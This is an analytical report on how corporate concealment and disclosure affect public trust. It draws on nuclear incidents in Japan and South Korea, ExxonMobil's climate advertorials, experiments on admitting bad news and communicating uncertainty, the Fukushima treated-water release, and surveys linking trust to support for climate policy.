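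Long-term acceptance of nuclear power in South Korea has not visibly suffered. In an April 2025 telephone survey of 2,000 people, commissioned by the Korea Energy Information & Culture Agency, which informs the public about energy, 87% called nuclear power necessary and 75.5% called the country's plants safe. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Energy Information & Culture Agency National Perception Survey Results* (2025) describes these as the highest figures in the series. Any effect of the concealment could have faded over thirteen years, or worries about energy could have outweighed it. These questions concern necessity and safety, so the answers don't show whether South Koreans would believe the operator if it denied that an incident had happened.

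### What Exxon's scientists projected and what the company told the public

Concealment by an oil company differs in that it does not usually involve a failure on a particular day. The American company Exxon began studying carbon dioxide in the late 1970s. In 1977 James Black, one of its senior scientists, told managers that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way humanity was changing the climate. The public learned about this research in 2015, when InsideClimate News published internal documents and a team from Columbia University's journalism school and the *Los Angeles Times* published a parallel investigation.

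Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, historians of science then at Harvard, tested whether ExxonMobil had told the public something different from what its scientists believed. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017), they analysed 187 documents from 1977 to 2014, including internal papers, scientific journal articles and "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of editorials) from the *New York Times*. They recorded each document's position on whether global warming is real and caused by people, allowing for reasonable scientific doubt.

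| Kind of document | Number | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in scientific journals | 72 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 80% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 12% |

The remaining 47 were other publications that had not gone through peer review. Of the advertorials, 81% expressed doubt.

The company's scientists also forecast warming accurately. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's projections from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the test. On average they projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C a decade, which matches the projections of university and government scientists at the time. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, with 100% for a perfect forecast. The company's projections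 averaged 67–75%, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion. In 2017 a spokesman called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and accused activists of paying for it. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which has supported campaigns against the company, did help finance the research, but that alone does not make the counts wrong. A more substantial objection came from Vijay Swarup, then ExxonMobil's head of research, who pointed out in a published comment that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged in 1999. Most of the early advertorials were Mobil's and most of the research was Exxon's, so a discrepancy between the two does not necessarily mean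 that either company contradicted itself.

In 2020, Supran and Oreskes largely rebutted the objection about the merger with more documents. They showed that Mobil had also taken part in mainstream climate research before the merger, that Exxon had publicly expressed doubt in its own name, and that the merged company continued to do so.

When the 2023 study appeared, an Exxon spokesman said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and the company pointed to its 2019 court victory over New York State's attorney general. The state had accused Exxon of misleading investors about how it allowed for future climate rules when it planned projects. The judge found that the state had not proved this, but added that nothing in the ruling absolved the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. The case concerned what Exxon told investors, so the ruling has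 little bearing on the advertorials.

A stronger defence is that Exxon's scientists published their work in journals. Their forecasts agreed with those of outside researchers, so the company had no secret knowledge of the climate. This report's definition of concealment includes withholding or falsifying information that others need. Scientists could easily get the information, but newspaper readers, who were unlikely to read a journal of atmospheric science, saw advertisements that stressed uncertainty. The evidence therefore better supports the charge that the company misrepresented to the public a science it understood well than the charge that it hid the science altogether. Accurate projections also don't prove that executives believed them, although the internal documents make it hard to argue that nobody had told them.

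### Learning that an oil company misled the public

How people respond to these revelations is much less clear than what the company did. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, fewer than one in ten adults said that they had a lot of trust in energy industry leaders to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change. The survey took place about a year after the documents became public, so it cannot show whether trust had been higher before. It also did not ask what people knew about the documents.

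The effect might be small because, as the calculation in the section on good and bad news shows, a discovery changes people's trust little if they already assumed the company was hiding things. It should matter most to people who had thought oil companies were honest. But they may also be the most likely to dismiss the story as the work of campaigners, just as some supporters of nuclear power explain away accidents.

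The experiments closest to this question warned people about misleading tactics. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), Sander van der Linden and colleagues told more than 2,000 Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. This raised participants' estimates of the agreement, but a misleading petition, supposedly from thousands of dissenting scientists, erased the gain. About a third of the gain survived when participants also read a short warning that politically motivated groups try to make it look as if scientists disagree, and about two thirds survived when the warning also explained what was wrong with the petition.

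In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker showed people how tobacco companies had used fake experts to suggest that scientists disagreed about smoking. Participants who then saw the same tactic in an argument about the climate were not swayed by it.

Both experiments suggest that exposing a deception can protect people's beliefs about science. Neither tested whether people trusted oil companies less afterwards or became more willing to support a carbon tax. After learning that a company paid to spread doubt, some people might want governments to restrain it, while others might conclude that everybody with power lies, including the government that proposes the tax. The second reaction would lower both trust in the company and support for the tax, so a fall in trust alone would be poor evidence that support had grown.

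### Whom the companies misled, and who could stop them

| Case | Whom the company misled | How long it lasted | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamaoka | The regulator, and through it the public | About 13 years | Nuclear Regulation Authority |
| Tokyo Electric's records | The regulator, and through it the public | More than ten years | Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency |
| "Meltdown" | The public | Two months for the word, five years for the reason | The company itself and an outside panel |
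| Kori 1 | The regulator and the public | About a month | Nuclear Safety and Security Commission |
| Exxon and Mobil | Newspaper readers | Advertorials from 1989 to 2004, internal documents public in 2015 | Courts |

In the Hamaoka, Kori 1 and inspection cases, the operator deceived the regulator on which everyone else relied. Residents near Hamaoka had never heard of a representative wave and had no need to, as long as an inspector understood it. Relying on a regulator saves the public effort, but it also means that one successful deception misleads everybody. Exxon and Mobil had no regulator to satisfy about the climate, and their advertisements directly encouraged readers to doubt climate scientists. The nuclear operators abused people's trust in them, whereas the oil companies tried to weaken trust in somebody else. If that worked, the effect would appear in surveys as lower trust in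 scientists, and few people would connect it to the oil companies' conduct.

The dangers also differ in how soon anyone could see them. A large earthquake could have tested Hamaoka's figures on any day, and a longer blackout at Kori 1 could have damaged fuel within days. Exxon's scientists did not expect warming to stand out from natural variation until about 2000. For most of the years the advertorials ran, readers could not have detected the company's deception from the weather. This delay makes deception about the climate easier to sustain. Holding anyone responsible is also harder, because by the time the harm is visible, the executives have retired and the company's emissions have mixed with everyone else's.

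A nuclear regulator can also withhold the approval an operator needs to run its reactors. Japan's regulator demanded documents from Chubu Electric, stopped a review and ordered the company to report the facts by a fixed date and the causes as soon as it had established them. The personal penalties were mild, but Chubu Electric lost an application it had worked on for more than a decade, and Hamaoka is its only nuclear plant. No comparable body licenses oil companies on condition that they describe climate science accurately. American states, counties and cities have sued oil companies since 2017, partly over misleading statements, but plaintiffs have to prove a particular legal wrong. Even a complete victory over one company would not bind the world's other oil producers.

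### Separating the effect of concealment from that of harm

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which White and Eiser asked people to imagine a nuclear plant. Trust fell steeply only when managers missed a danger and hid it, which suggests that people forgive error more readily than concealment, though those who live near a real plant may react differently.

Real events offer partial comparisons. The residents near Tianwan in China show roughly what an accident does without local concealment. After an accident in another country, with no new evidence that their own officials had lied, their trust fell far less than their perceived risk rose. At Hamaoka there were years of falsification but no accident, and national acceptance showed no obvious fall. After Fukushima, when Japan had both an accident and concealment, *Japanese Wary of Nuclear Energy* (Pew Research Center, 2012)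 found that 70% of Japanese people wanted to reduce their country's reliance on nuclear power. The survey questions differ, and by 2026 rising fuel costs were pushing people towards nuclear power. Still, these cases suggest that accidents affect acceptance more than concealment does, and that concealment probably damages trust instead, which the polls after Hamaoka did not measure.

In 2012 more than 160,000 residents of Shizuoka Prefecture signed a petition for a vote on whether Hamaoka should ever restart, and the prefectural assembly rejected the petition. Any survey in Shizuoka today would include people who distrusted the plant long before they heard of manipulated waves.

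Researchers could still allow for this if a pollster had asked about trust in electricity companies in 2025 and asked again now. They would take the change in the region that Chubu Electric serves and subtract the change in, say, Kyushu in the far south-west:

effect of Hamaoka = (trust now − trust in 2025, Chubu region) − (trust now − trust in 2025, Kyushu)

Fuel prices and national politics affect both regions and would mostly cancel out. Any effect the scandal had in Kyushu would also cancel out. People there read the same news and may have begun to wonder about their own utility. The estimate would therefore capture only the extra damage to Chubu Electric and miss the damage to the industry.

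No such regional comparison exists for oil companies, because everyone is exposed to the same climate and the same advertising, so an experiment would work better. Researchers could tell one group what burning oil does to the climate, and tell another group the same thing plus what an oil company's scientists had projected while its advertisements expressed doubt. Both groups would know about the harm, so any difference in their trust in oil companies or support for a carbon tax would come from learning about the deception.

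## What disclosure gains and costs

Chubu Electric told the regulator about its earthquake figures only after inspectors had asked for the documents that would expose them. An operator that discovers a problem before anyone else can announce it or hope that nobody notices. If it announces the problem, people learn that the plant has a fault and that the operator admitted something it could have hidden. The admission may raise trust while the fault lowers acceptance.

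### Breaking one's own bad news

Trial lawyers often mention a weak point in their own case before the other side can, and researchers call this "stealing thunder". In a 2005 study of company crises by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, people who read that a company had announced a crisis itself found the company more credible and the crisis less severe than people who read that someone else had exposed it.

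Audiences may wonder why anyone would admit to something they could have hidden. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, had 201 Canadian students read about a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had taken money from a prohibited donor. Some students learned this from a committee that oversees donations, and others from the politician, who in some versions explained why he had come forward or how his team had found the problem. Across this and five similar experiments, some about a doctor who had committed malpractice, either explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert. An operator that explains its admission may therefore repair its reputation for honesty without restoring confidence in its competence.

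An explanation can also backfire. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues give the examples of someone who confesses only because an employee has threatened to go public, and someone who found the fault by luck because nobody was doing regular checks. Speaking early is risky too. Crisis managers have told researchers that they often hold back details at first because they may have to correct them later.

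People may also discount an admission that looks like public relations. In the experiment reported in *Weathering the crisis* (2016), announcing its own crisis worked for an organisation when participants were not explicitly aware that it was trying to persuade them. People who live near a nuclear plant are likely to be well aware of such an attempt when the operator wants permission to restart the plant.

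These experiments compare admitting a fault with having someone else expose it, so they do not show that an operator gains by admitting a fault that nobody would have found. For an executive who cares only about reputation, the choice depends on the chance of discovery. If exposure would reduce trust three times as much as an admission, admitting the fault is better for reputation only when the chance of exposure is above one in three. The managers at Kori 1 presumably thought the chance was lower. Protecting whistleblowers and giving inspectors access to original data raise the chance of exposure, so that honesty benefits even operators that do not value it.

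### When trust rises and acceptance falls

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague messages about a vaccine or open ones that described its good features or its drawbacks. Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

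When a nuclear operator announces a leak, people can reasonably trust the operator more and worry more about the plant. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound plant has a leak in one year out of ten and a badly built one in four years out of ten, and that a candid operator announces nine leaks in ten and a secretive one three in ten. An announced leak then triples the odds that the operator is candid (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3) and cuts the odds that the plant is sound to a quarter of what they were (0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25). A resident who had thought it 50% likely that the operator was candid and 80% likely that the plant was sound would now put those chances at 75% and 50%.

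The vaccine result probably applies better to regulators than to operators. A health authority that describes a vaccine's side effects is being honest about a product someone else made, like a nuclear regulator that reports a utility's cracked pipe. A utility that reports its own cracked pipe is also admitting that it may have failed, so it may gain less trust.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment on nuclear power. The researchers randomly gave 1,034 British adults one of two texts about building a new plant. One drew on government policy documents and argued for the plant. The other gave drawbacks as well as benefits, explained how uncertain the evidence was and corrected likely misunderstandings. Neither text named its source. The scores below run from 1 to 7.

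| Rating | One-sided text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Trustworthiness of those who produced it | 4.35 | 4.63 |

Readers found the balanced text more trustworthy, but those who had read the one-sided text were more willing to support a new plant. The gains in trust were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and came from people who were initially neutral or hostile to nuclear power. The difference in support was similar whatever people's initial views of nuclear power. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support for a new plant before people read the texts, so they cannot tell whether the one-sided text raised it or the balanced one lowered it.

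Openness does not always reduce acceptance. In a companion study with 1,959 people, a balanced text about COVID-19 vaccines and a one-sided text from the National Health Service led to similar levels of trust and intention to get vaccinated. Most participants already thought the vaccines safe and effective, so the balanced text had few sceptics to persuade. Unclear or incomplete communication may make people more sceptical. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines. Nearly 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about the disease had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of these people blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that officials had left out key information.

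Information sessions run by people who favour a technology often resemble the one-sided text. *Dynamics of Canadian perceptions of low-dose radiation following science-based educational communication sessions* (Sahagún-Aguilar and Hurlbert, 2026) reports on 18 focus groups held with 150 people in Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario in late 2023. Each group watched a scientist's recorded ten-minute talk about one of two infographics. One compared low doses of radiation with everyday exposures, such as those from food, and the other described safety rules in hospitals and nuclear plants. Experts from the Canadian Nuclear Society, a professional body for the nuclear field, had approved both infographics.

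After seeing the infographics, participants generally thought low-dose radiation was safer than they had before. Among those who began neutral, between 40% and 67% moved to a favourable view, depending on the province and the infographic. But in Alberta, 31% of those who began favourable became neutral or negative after seeing the safety rules. Some participants asked how the rules protected workers in nuclear plants, so a partial explanation may have raised a worry without settling it.

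The study had no comparison group, and each combination of province and infographic involved only 21 to 28 people. About 70% of participants made positive comments about scientists, but the researchers collected these comments only after the sessions, in which a scientist had just spoken. The comments therefore do not show that the sessions raised trust. Participants rated their perceived risk from radiation, which can fall without any change in their opinion of an operator or regulator.

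### Why candour may pay later

An admission may reduce acceptance at first, but it makes later silence more reassuring. In the earlier example, a candid operator announces most leaks, so a year without an announcement is fairly good evidence that there was no leak. The same silence from a secretive operator is much weaker evidence.

| Operator | Chance of a silent year if the plant is sound | Chance if it is badly built | Ratio | Silent years needed to offset one leak |
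|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.91 | 0.64 | 1.42 | 4 |
| Secretive | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 14 |

After a leak, a resident who knows the operator is candid needs about four years without another reported leak to think as well of the plant as before, compared with about fourteen years if the resident knows the operator is secretive.

Where the law requires operators to report faults, announcing a leak reveals little about an operator's candour, because a secretive operator would have to announce it too. But silence from any plant becomes reassuring, as long as the regulator catches operators that break the law.

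No experiment described here followed people for years, so this long-run gain is an argument rather than a finding. But an experiment by Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, supports it. They showed 328 British adults a government statement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, followed by conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated fell more among people who had first read a confident statement than among those who had read an uncertain one. A government that reassures people can lose their trust later if the facts turn out to be worse.

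### Saying how uncertain a number is

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Early research on environmental health risks by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic partly supports this fear. Most people in their first study thought a government was being honest when it gave a range instead of a single number. In a follow-up, as many people disagreed with this as agreed, and about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*.

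*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows trust on a scale of 1 to 7.

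| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The results were much the same for climate change as for tigers. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and barely affected trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. They suggest that a general admission that the figure might be wrong looks more like a sign of incompetence than a precise range does.

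They also tested a range in October 2019, in a BBC News website article reporting that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Some readers saw that figure with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, the range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, later found a similar result with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people, though trust in the number may have fallen slightly.

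These findings should apply to much of what climate scientists report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that the world had warmed by 1.09°C since the late nineteenth century, with a range of 0.95 to 1.20°C. People probably accept a range like that without losing trust in the scientists. The findings apply less clearly to forecasts, because forecasts depend partly on what governments decide, and van der Bles and colleagues studied only uncertainty about the past and present.

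Estimates of the chance of a reactor accident are even harder to communicate, because they can differ by a factor of ten or more. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling or halving a range barely changed how uncertain people thought the figure was. They suspect that people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow without something to compare it with. A regulator could therefore publish a very wide range for the chance of a meltdown and lose no trust, because few people would realize how imprecise the estimate was.

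Stating uncertainty helps people only if the uncertainty is real, and exaggerating it can mislead them as badly as hiding it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed how it communicated about vaccines. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a study of nearly 3,000 Americans in which stressing uncertainty where the evidence is clear made people think vaccines were riskier. Exxon and Mobil ran advertisements that stressed uncertainty about climate science their own researchers understood well.

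### Water and soil from Fukushima

Japan began releasing treated water from Fukushima Daiichi into the Pacific on 24 August 2023. More than a million tonnes had built up in tanks, mostly from cooling the melted fuel and from groundwater. A treatment system removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen. Tokyo Electric therefore dilutes the water until it contains less than 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre, a fortieth of Japan's legal limit for release. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay a second.)

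The company had already damaged its case for releasing the water. For years it had described tritium as the main problem, but in 2018, after press reports, it acknowledged that most of the water in the tanks still contained other radioactive substances above the limits for release. It promised to treat that water again. In 2015, the government and the company had also assured local fishing cooperatives in writing that they would not dispose of the water without the understanding of those concerned. Fishing leaders still opposed the release when it began.

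The government invited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, to check the plan. In July 2023 the agency concluded that the plan met international safety standards and that the release would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. It said its report was neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of the release. The agency opened an office at the plant and tests the water independently.

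In a joint poll in May 2023 by the newspapers *Yomiuri* of Japan and *Hankook Ilbo* of South Korea, 60% of Japanese respondents approved of the plan and 84% of South Koreans opposed it. South Korea's government held daily briefings to calm fears, but in a Gallup Korea poll in late June, 78% of respondents were worried about pollution of the sea and seafood. Both polls took place before the agency's final report, so they cannot show whether the report changed people's minds.

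In Japan, more people accepted the release of treated water from Fukushima than were satisfied with the government's explanation of it. About four in five respondents to a Kyodo News poll shortly before the release thought the government had not explained it well enough. Just afterwards, a *Yomiuri* poll found 57% in favour and a *Nikkei* poll 67%. People may have decided that the water had to go somewhere, whatever they thought of those in charge.

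China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the release began. In September 2024 the two governments agreed on wider monitoring under the agency, in which Chinese scientists could take part, and in June 2025 China lifted the ban for most of Japan. That November, during a quarrel over Taiwan, Chinese officials told Japan that they were stopping imports again. Monitoring seems to have helped end the ban, but it could not prevent an unrelated dispute from disrupting the trade.

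Data on doses also don't address some worries. Xiao, Matsunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Radiation Risk Perception and Interest in Tritiated Water*, surveyed 1,728 people from Tomioka, a town within 20 kilometres of the plant, before the release and found that about 70% wanted to know more about the water. But in a May 2021 survey that the researchers cite, the most common concern about the release was new damage to the area's reputation (40.9%), and only 11.0% were most concerned about health. Someone who expects customers to refuse local fish will not feel much better on learning that the fish is safe unless the customers believe it too.

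Japan stores soil from the clean-up for up to 30 years at a site of about 16 square kilometres in Okuma and Futaba, the towns next to the plant. *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage* reports a survey of 1,558 people from these two towns and Tomioka, most of whom had not moved back. Of those who answered the question, 57.7% trusted what the authorities told them about the site, though only 14.9% said "yes" and the rest of this group said "probably yes".

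Trust and acceptance usually went together. About 70% of those who accepted the site trusted the information, compared with 13% of those who rejected it. But 47% of those who distrusted the information accepted the site. They may have thought the soil had to go somewhere, as many Japanese people who accepted the water release thought about the water.

About three-quarters of respondents wanted to know more about the soil. Those who trusted the authorities were most interested in how Japan would reuse it, while those who did not were more interested in its effects on the environment (61.3%) and health (59.5%). Officials who mostly explain reuse plans are therefore answering the questions of people who already trust them. The survey cannot show whether disclosure raised trust because the researchers did not compare people who had received different amounts of information.

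### Giving people power as well as information

In Slovic's study, students rated how much different news about a nuclear plant would affect their trust. A local board with the power to close the plant got a 6 or 7 out of 7 from 38.4% of them, far more than any other good news did. The board may have had a larger effect because it has more diagnostic value. A careless operator can publish a safety report almost as easily as a careful one, but it has far more to fear than a careful one from neighbours who can shut the plant down.

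Few real bodies have that much power. The table lists some that have it and some that resemble Slovic's board in other ways.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sacramento's public utility district, California | All voters in the district | Voted to close the Rancho Seco reactor in 1989 |
| Swedish municipalities | Elected councils | Veto a nuclear waste repository, with narrow exceptions |
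| Shin-Kori citizens' panel, South Korea, 2017 | 471 members of the public | Decided the fate of two partly built reactors, because the government had promised to follow its verdict |
| Local information commissions, France | Elected officials, campaigners, unions and experts | Question operators and commission their own studies |
| Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, California | Three experts appointed by state officials | Inspect the plant and make recommendations |
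| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa community group, Japan | Residents for, against and undecided about the plant | Question the operator and officials at regular public meetings |

The Sacramento vote is the closest match to Slovic's board. About 53% of voters chose to close Rancho Seco, a reactor with a long record of breakdowns, and the utility district that owned it shut it down the next day. Operators have good reason to resist this kind of oversight, so accepting it would be strong evidence of good faith.

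Swedish municipalities can veto a nuclear waste repository. In the 1990s voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further studies for a repository, and SKB, the company that manages the country's nuclear waste, left. In 2020 the council of Östhammar, which already had a nuclear plant, approved a repository by 38 votes to 11. SKB's polls there had found large majorities in favour. A community that knows it can refuse may find it easier to agree, but Östhammar's residents also had decades of experience with nuclear power and jobs that depended on it.

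The South Korean panel shows how opinion can change when ordinary people have time, information and a real decision to make. In an early survey, 36.6% of the members wanted to resume building the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. After weeks of study and a three-day final meeting, 59.5% voted to resume, but 53.2% also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. More than nine in ten said they would respect a verdict they disagreed with. This is good evidence that the members trusted the process, but it does not show that they trusted the operator, or that people who had only read about the panel trusted the process too.

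The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa group began in 2003, after Tokyo Electric admitted falsifying inspection records. Its members can press the company on any subject, but they cannot stop the reactors. Slovic's result does not show how much trust such a body would win, because the 103 students in his study rated a hypothetical board that could close the plant. None of these cases includes measurements of trust in the operator before and after the change, with a similar community for comparison. Slovic's study is still the best evidence that sharing power raises trust.

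### Making it possible to check

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* and in her BBC Reith Lectures, both from 2002, that institutions should aim to be trustworthy and give people the evidence to judge for themselves, rather than try to win more trust. People who trust a dishonest company are worse off than people who doubt it, so the goal is for people to trust trustworthy institutions and distrust the rest.

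O'Neill thinks transparency often fails to provide this evidence. An institution can publish thousands of pages that nobody outside it can follow. Publication reduces secrecy but does not stop deception, and people may write less honestly if they know that everything they write will become public. To place trust well, people need to be able to ask questions, test the answers and withdraw their trust if the answers are bad. She is also wary of audits with detailed targets, which can distract professionals from their real work and require people to trust the auditors instead.

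Dominic Brennan, a researcher in California, applies her argument to reactors in *Nuclear Power: Rebuilding Trust in an Audit Agenda* (2026). Brennan argues that audits and regulation can make the industry more trustworthy without making people trust it. Each new layer of procedure makes it harder to see who is responsible, and expensive safety measures can make people wonder why a safe technology needs them. Brennan does not expect more education to solve this, because nobody can master the risks of every source of energy. Brennan argues that the industry should first encourage people to care about the energy problem as a whole, including the harm the present system already does, and that people who care will then ask better questions.

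The advice fits what residents near Fukushima said they wanted to know, which depended on their worries. But Brennan describes nuclear power's difficulty as "misplaced mistrust", which assumes that the industry deserves more trust than it gets. At Hamaoka, residents who distrusted Chubu Electric were right about the company, even if they had never heard of its earthquake calculations. O'Neill's own standard is more demanding because it requires the industry to give people a way to check whether their distrust is misplaced.

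Defenders of transparency have a good reply to O'Neill, which is that publication can work even if almost nobody reads the material, because a few capable critics can check it for everyone else. A Shizuoka resident could not have judged Chubu Electric's simulated earthquakes, but a university seismologist might have noticed the manipulation if the company had been obliged to publish every wave it generated, including those it discarded. The experiments on openness also suggest that people take candour as a sign of honesty, even when they cannot check the details.

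Residents would still have to decide which seismologist to believe, as O'Neill could answer, but that is easier than judging the simulations, especially if critics with different loyalties agree. An anti-nuclear group and a pro-nuclear engineer who both find the calculations sound are more convincing than either alone. Released data therefore reassure people only if someone competent and independent examines them, and critics can check only what institutions release.

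Some philosophers argue that openness can undermine trust that scientists deserve. Stephen John uses climate science as an example. Many people imagine that good scientists never argue or adjust their methods, so seeing ordinary research may shock them. In 2009 hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics treated informal remarks as evidence of fraud, though later inquiries found none. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* raises the possibility that officials could do more good by controlling what they reveal, but questions whether they can know when that is true. Officials who made misleading claims about face masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, partly to protect supplies, faced a backlash that may have damaged trust for years.

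The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advises nuclear regulators to explain their decisions in plain language, consult people wherever they live and show how they used what people told them. It also warns that too much information can obscure a decision, but it doesn't settle the tension between these ideas. In a survey at one of its workshops on risk communication, which drew people from 33 countries and regions, about 75% of participants called trustworthiness a communicator's most important characteristic. Many of them were probably professionals in the field, so the result is better evidence of what regulators believe than of what residents want.

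The agency asks each regulator to assess itself against the guide. O'Neill's argument suggests a harder test, in which outsiders choose what to examine and see the original records. Japan's regulator discovered what Chubu Electric had done only when it stopped relying on the company's summaries and asked for the contractor's reports. Residents and independent experts could likewise ask the regulator for its original records.

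## Trust and support for climate policy

Utilities mostly reassure people and climate scientists mostly warn them, so trust should lower the perceived risk of reactors and raise the perceived risk of climate change. A nuclear regulator both judges a danger and controls it, since it can shut a plant it finds unsafe. For climate change, scientists only measure and forecast, and governments decide what to tax, ban or subsidise. A driver can therefore accept what scientists say about warming and still oppose a fuel tax because they expect the finance ministry to waste the money.

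### Trust that reassures and trust that alarms

A simple formula captures how the same trust can push people in opposite directions:

new judgment = own judgment + *t* × (source's judgment − own judgment)

*t* is a person's trust in a source, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt its view completely. Suppose a villager rates dangers from 0 to 10 and, before hearing from any source, gives the local reactor 6 and climate change 4. The utility's engineers give the reactor 2, and climate scientists give climate change 8. If the villager's *t* is 0.25 for both sources, both ratings become 5. If it is 0.75, the reactor's rating falls to 3 and climate change's rises to 7.

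The London students who took advice about risky activities roughly fitted the formula, moving towards whichever adviser they trusted. Climate surveys fit it less well. In *Personal Efficacy, the Information Environment, and Attitudes Toward Global Warming* (2008), Paul Kellstedt, Sammy Zahran and Arnold Vedlitz found that Americans with more confidence in scientists were less concerned about global warming, the reverse of what the formula predicts. One plausible reason is that some people trust scientists to solve the problem as well as to describe it. Scientists would then reassure them, as a competent reactor operator does.

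In *The Association of Knowledge with Concern About Global Warming* (2009), Ariel Malka, Jon Krosnick and Gary Langer asked more narrowly whether Americans trusted scientists to provide reliable information about the environment. Among those who did, people who said they knew more about global warming were more concerned about it. Among those sceptical of scientists, people who said they knew more were generally no more concerned. This supports the idea that trust in a warning raises perceived risk, although people who already worry about the climate may trust scientists because they agree with them.

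### How far people trust scientists

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, conducted mostly in 2022 and 2023, that tested the claim, common since the COVID-19 pandemic, that trust in science is in crisis. Trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, based on twelve questions about scientists' competence, honesty, good will and openness. Even Albania, the lowest-scoring country, averaged 3.05, just above the midpoint.

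In the terms used here, people had more confidence in scientists' ability than trust in their motives. About 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most of them honest and 56% thought them concerned about people's wellbeing. Even so, most people wanted scientists to take an active part in society and policymaking, according to Social Science Space's *Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists* (2025), an article by members of the research team.

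People may trust climate scientists differently from scientists in general because they associate climate scientists with one side of a political argument. Omid Ghasemi and colleagues compared trust in the two groups using the same 68-country survey and found that people trusted climate scientists slightly less. In North America and parts of Europe, people on the political right trusted both groups less than people on the left did.

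One survey cannot show a trend, but pollsters in a few countries have asked the same question repeatedly. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they have confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The share with a great deal or a fair amount fell from 87% in April 2020, early in the pandemic, to 73% in October 2023, then rose to 76% a year later. The United States is unusually polarised, so its decline is weak evidence about trust in the other 67 countries.

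Climate policy needs more than the trust in scientists that these figures show. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016) found that believing in climate change had only a small to moderate effect on people's willingness to act in climate-friendly ways.

### What goes with support for climate taxes and laws

A later meta-analysis focused on support for taxes and laws meant to limit climate change. It pooled 89 datasets from 33 countries, with 119,465 participants, and calculated how strongly support correlated with each of fifteen variables. The last column below squares the correlation, which gives the share of the differences in support that each variable could account for on its own.

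| What people thought or knew | Correlation with support | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is fair | 0.65 | 42% |
| The policy will work | 0.54 | 29% |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 | 23% |
| Perceived risk from climate change | 0.31 | 10% |
| Trust | 0.23 | 5% |
| Belief that people are changing the climate | 0.23 | 5% |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 | 2% |

Trust in government is more weakly correlated with support for climate policy than perceived fairness and effectiveness are. Trust may affect support through these perceptions, since people who trust the government may be more likely to expect a tax to be fair and to cut emissions. But the simple correlation between trust and support already includes any such indirect effect, so it is no reason to revise the figure upward.

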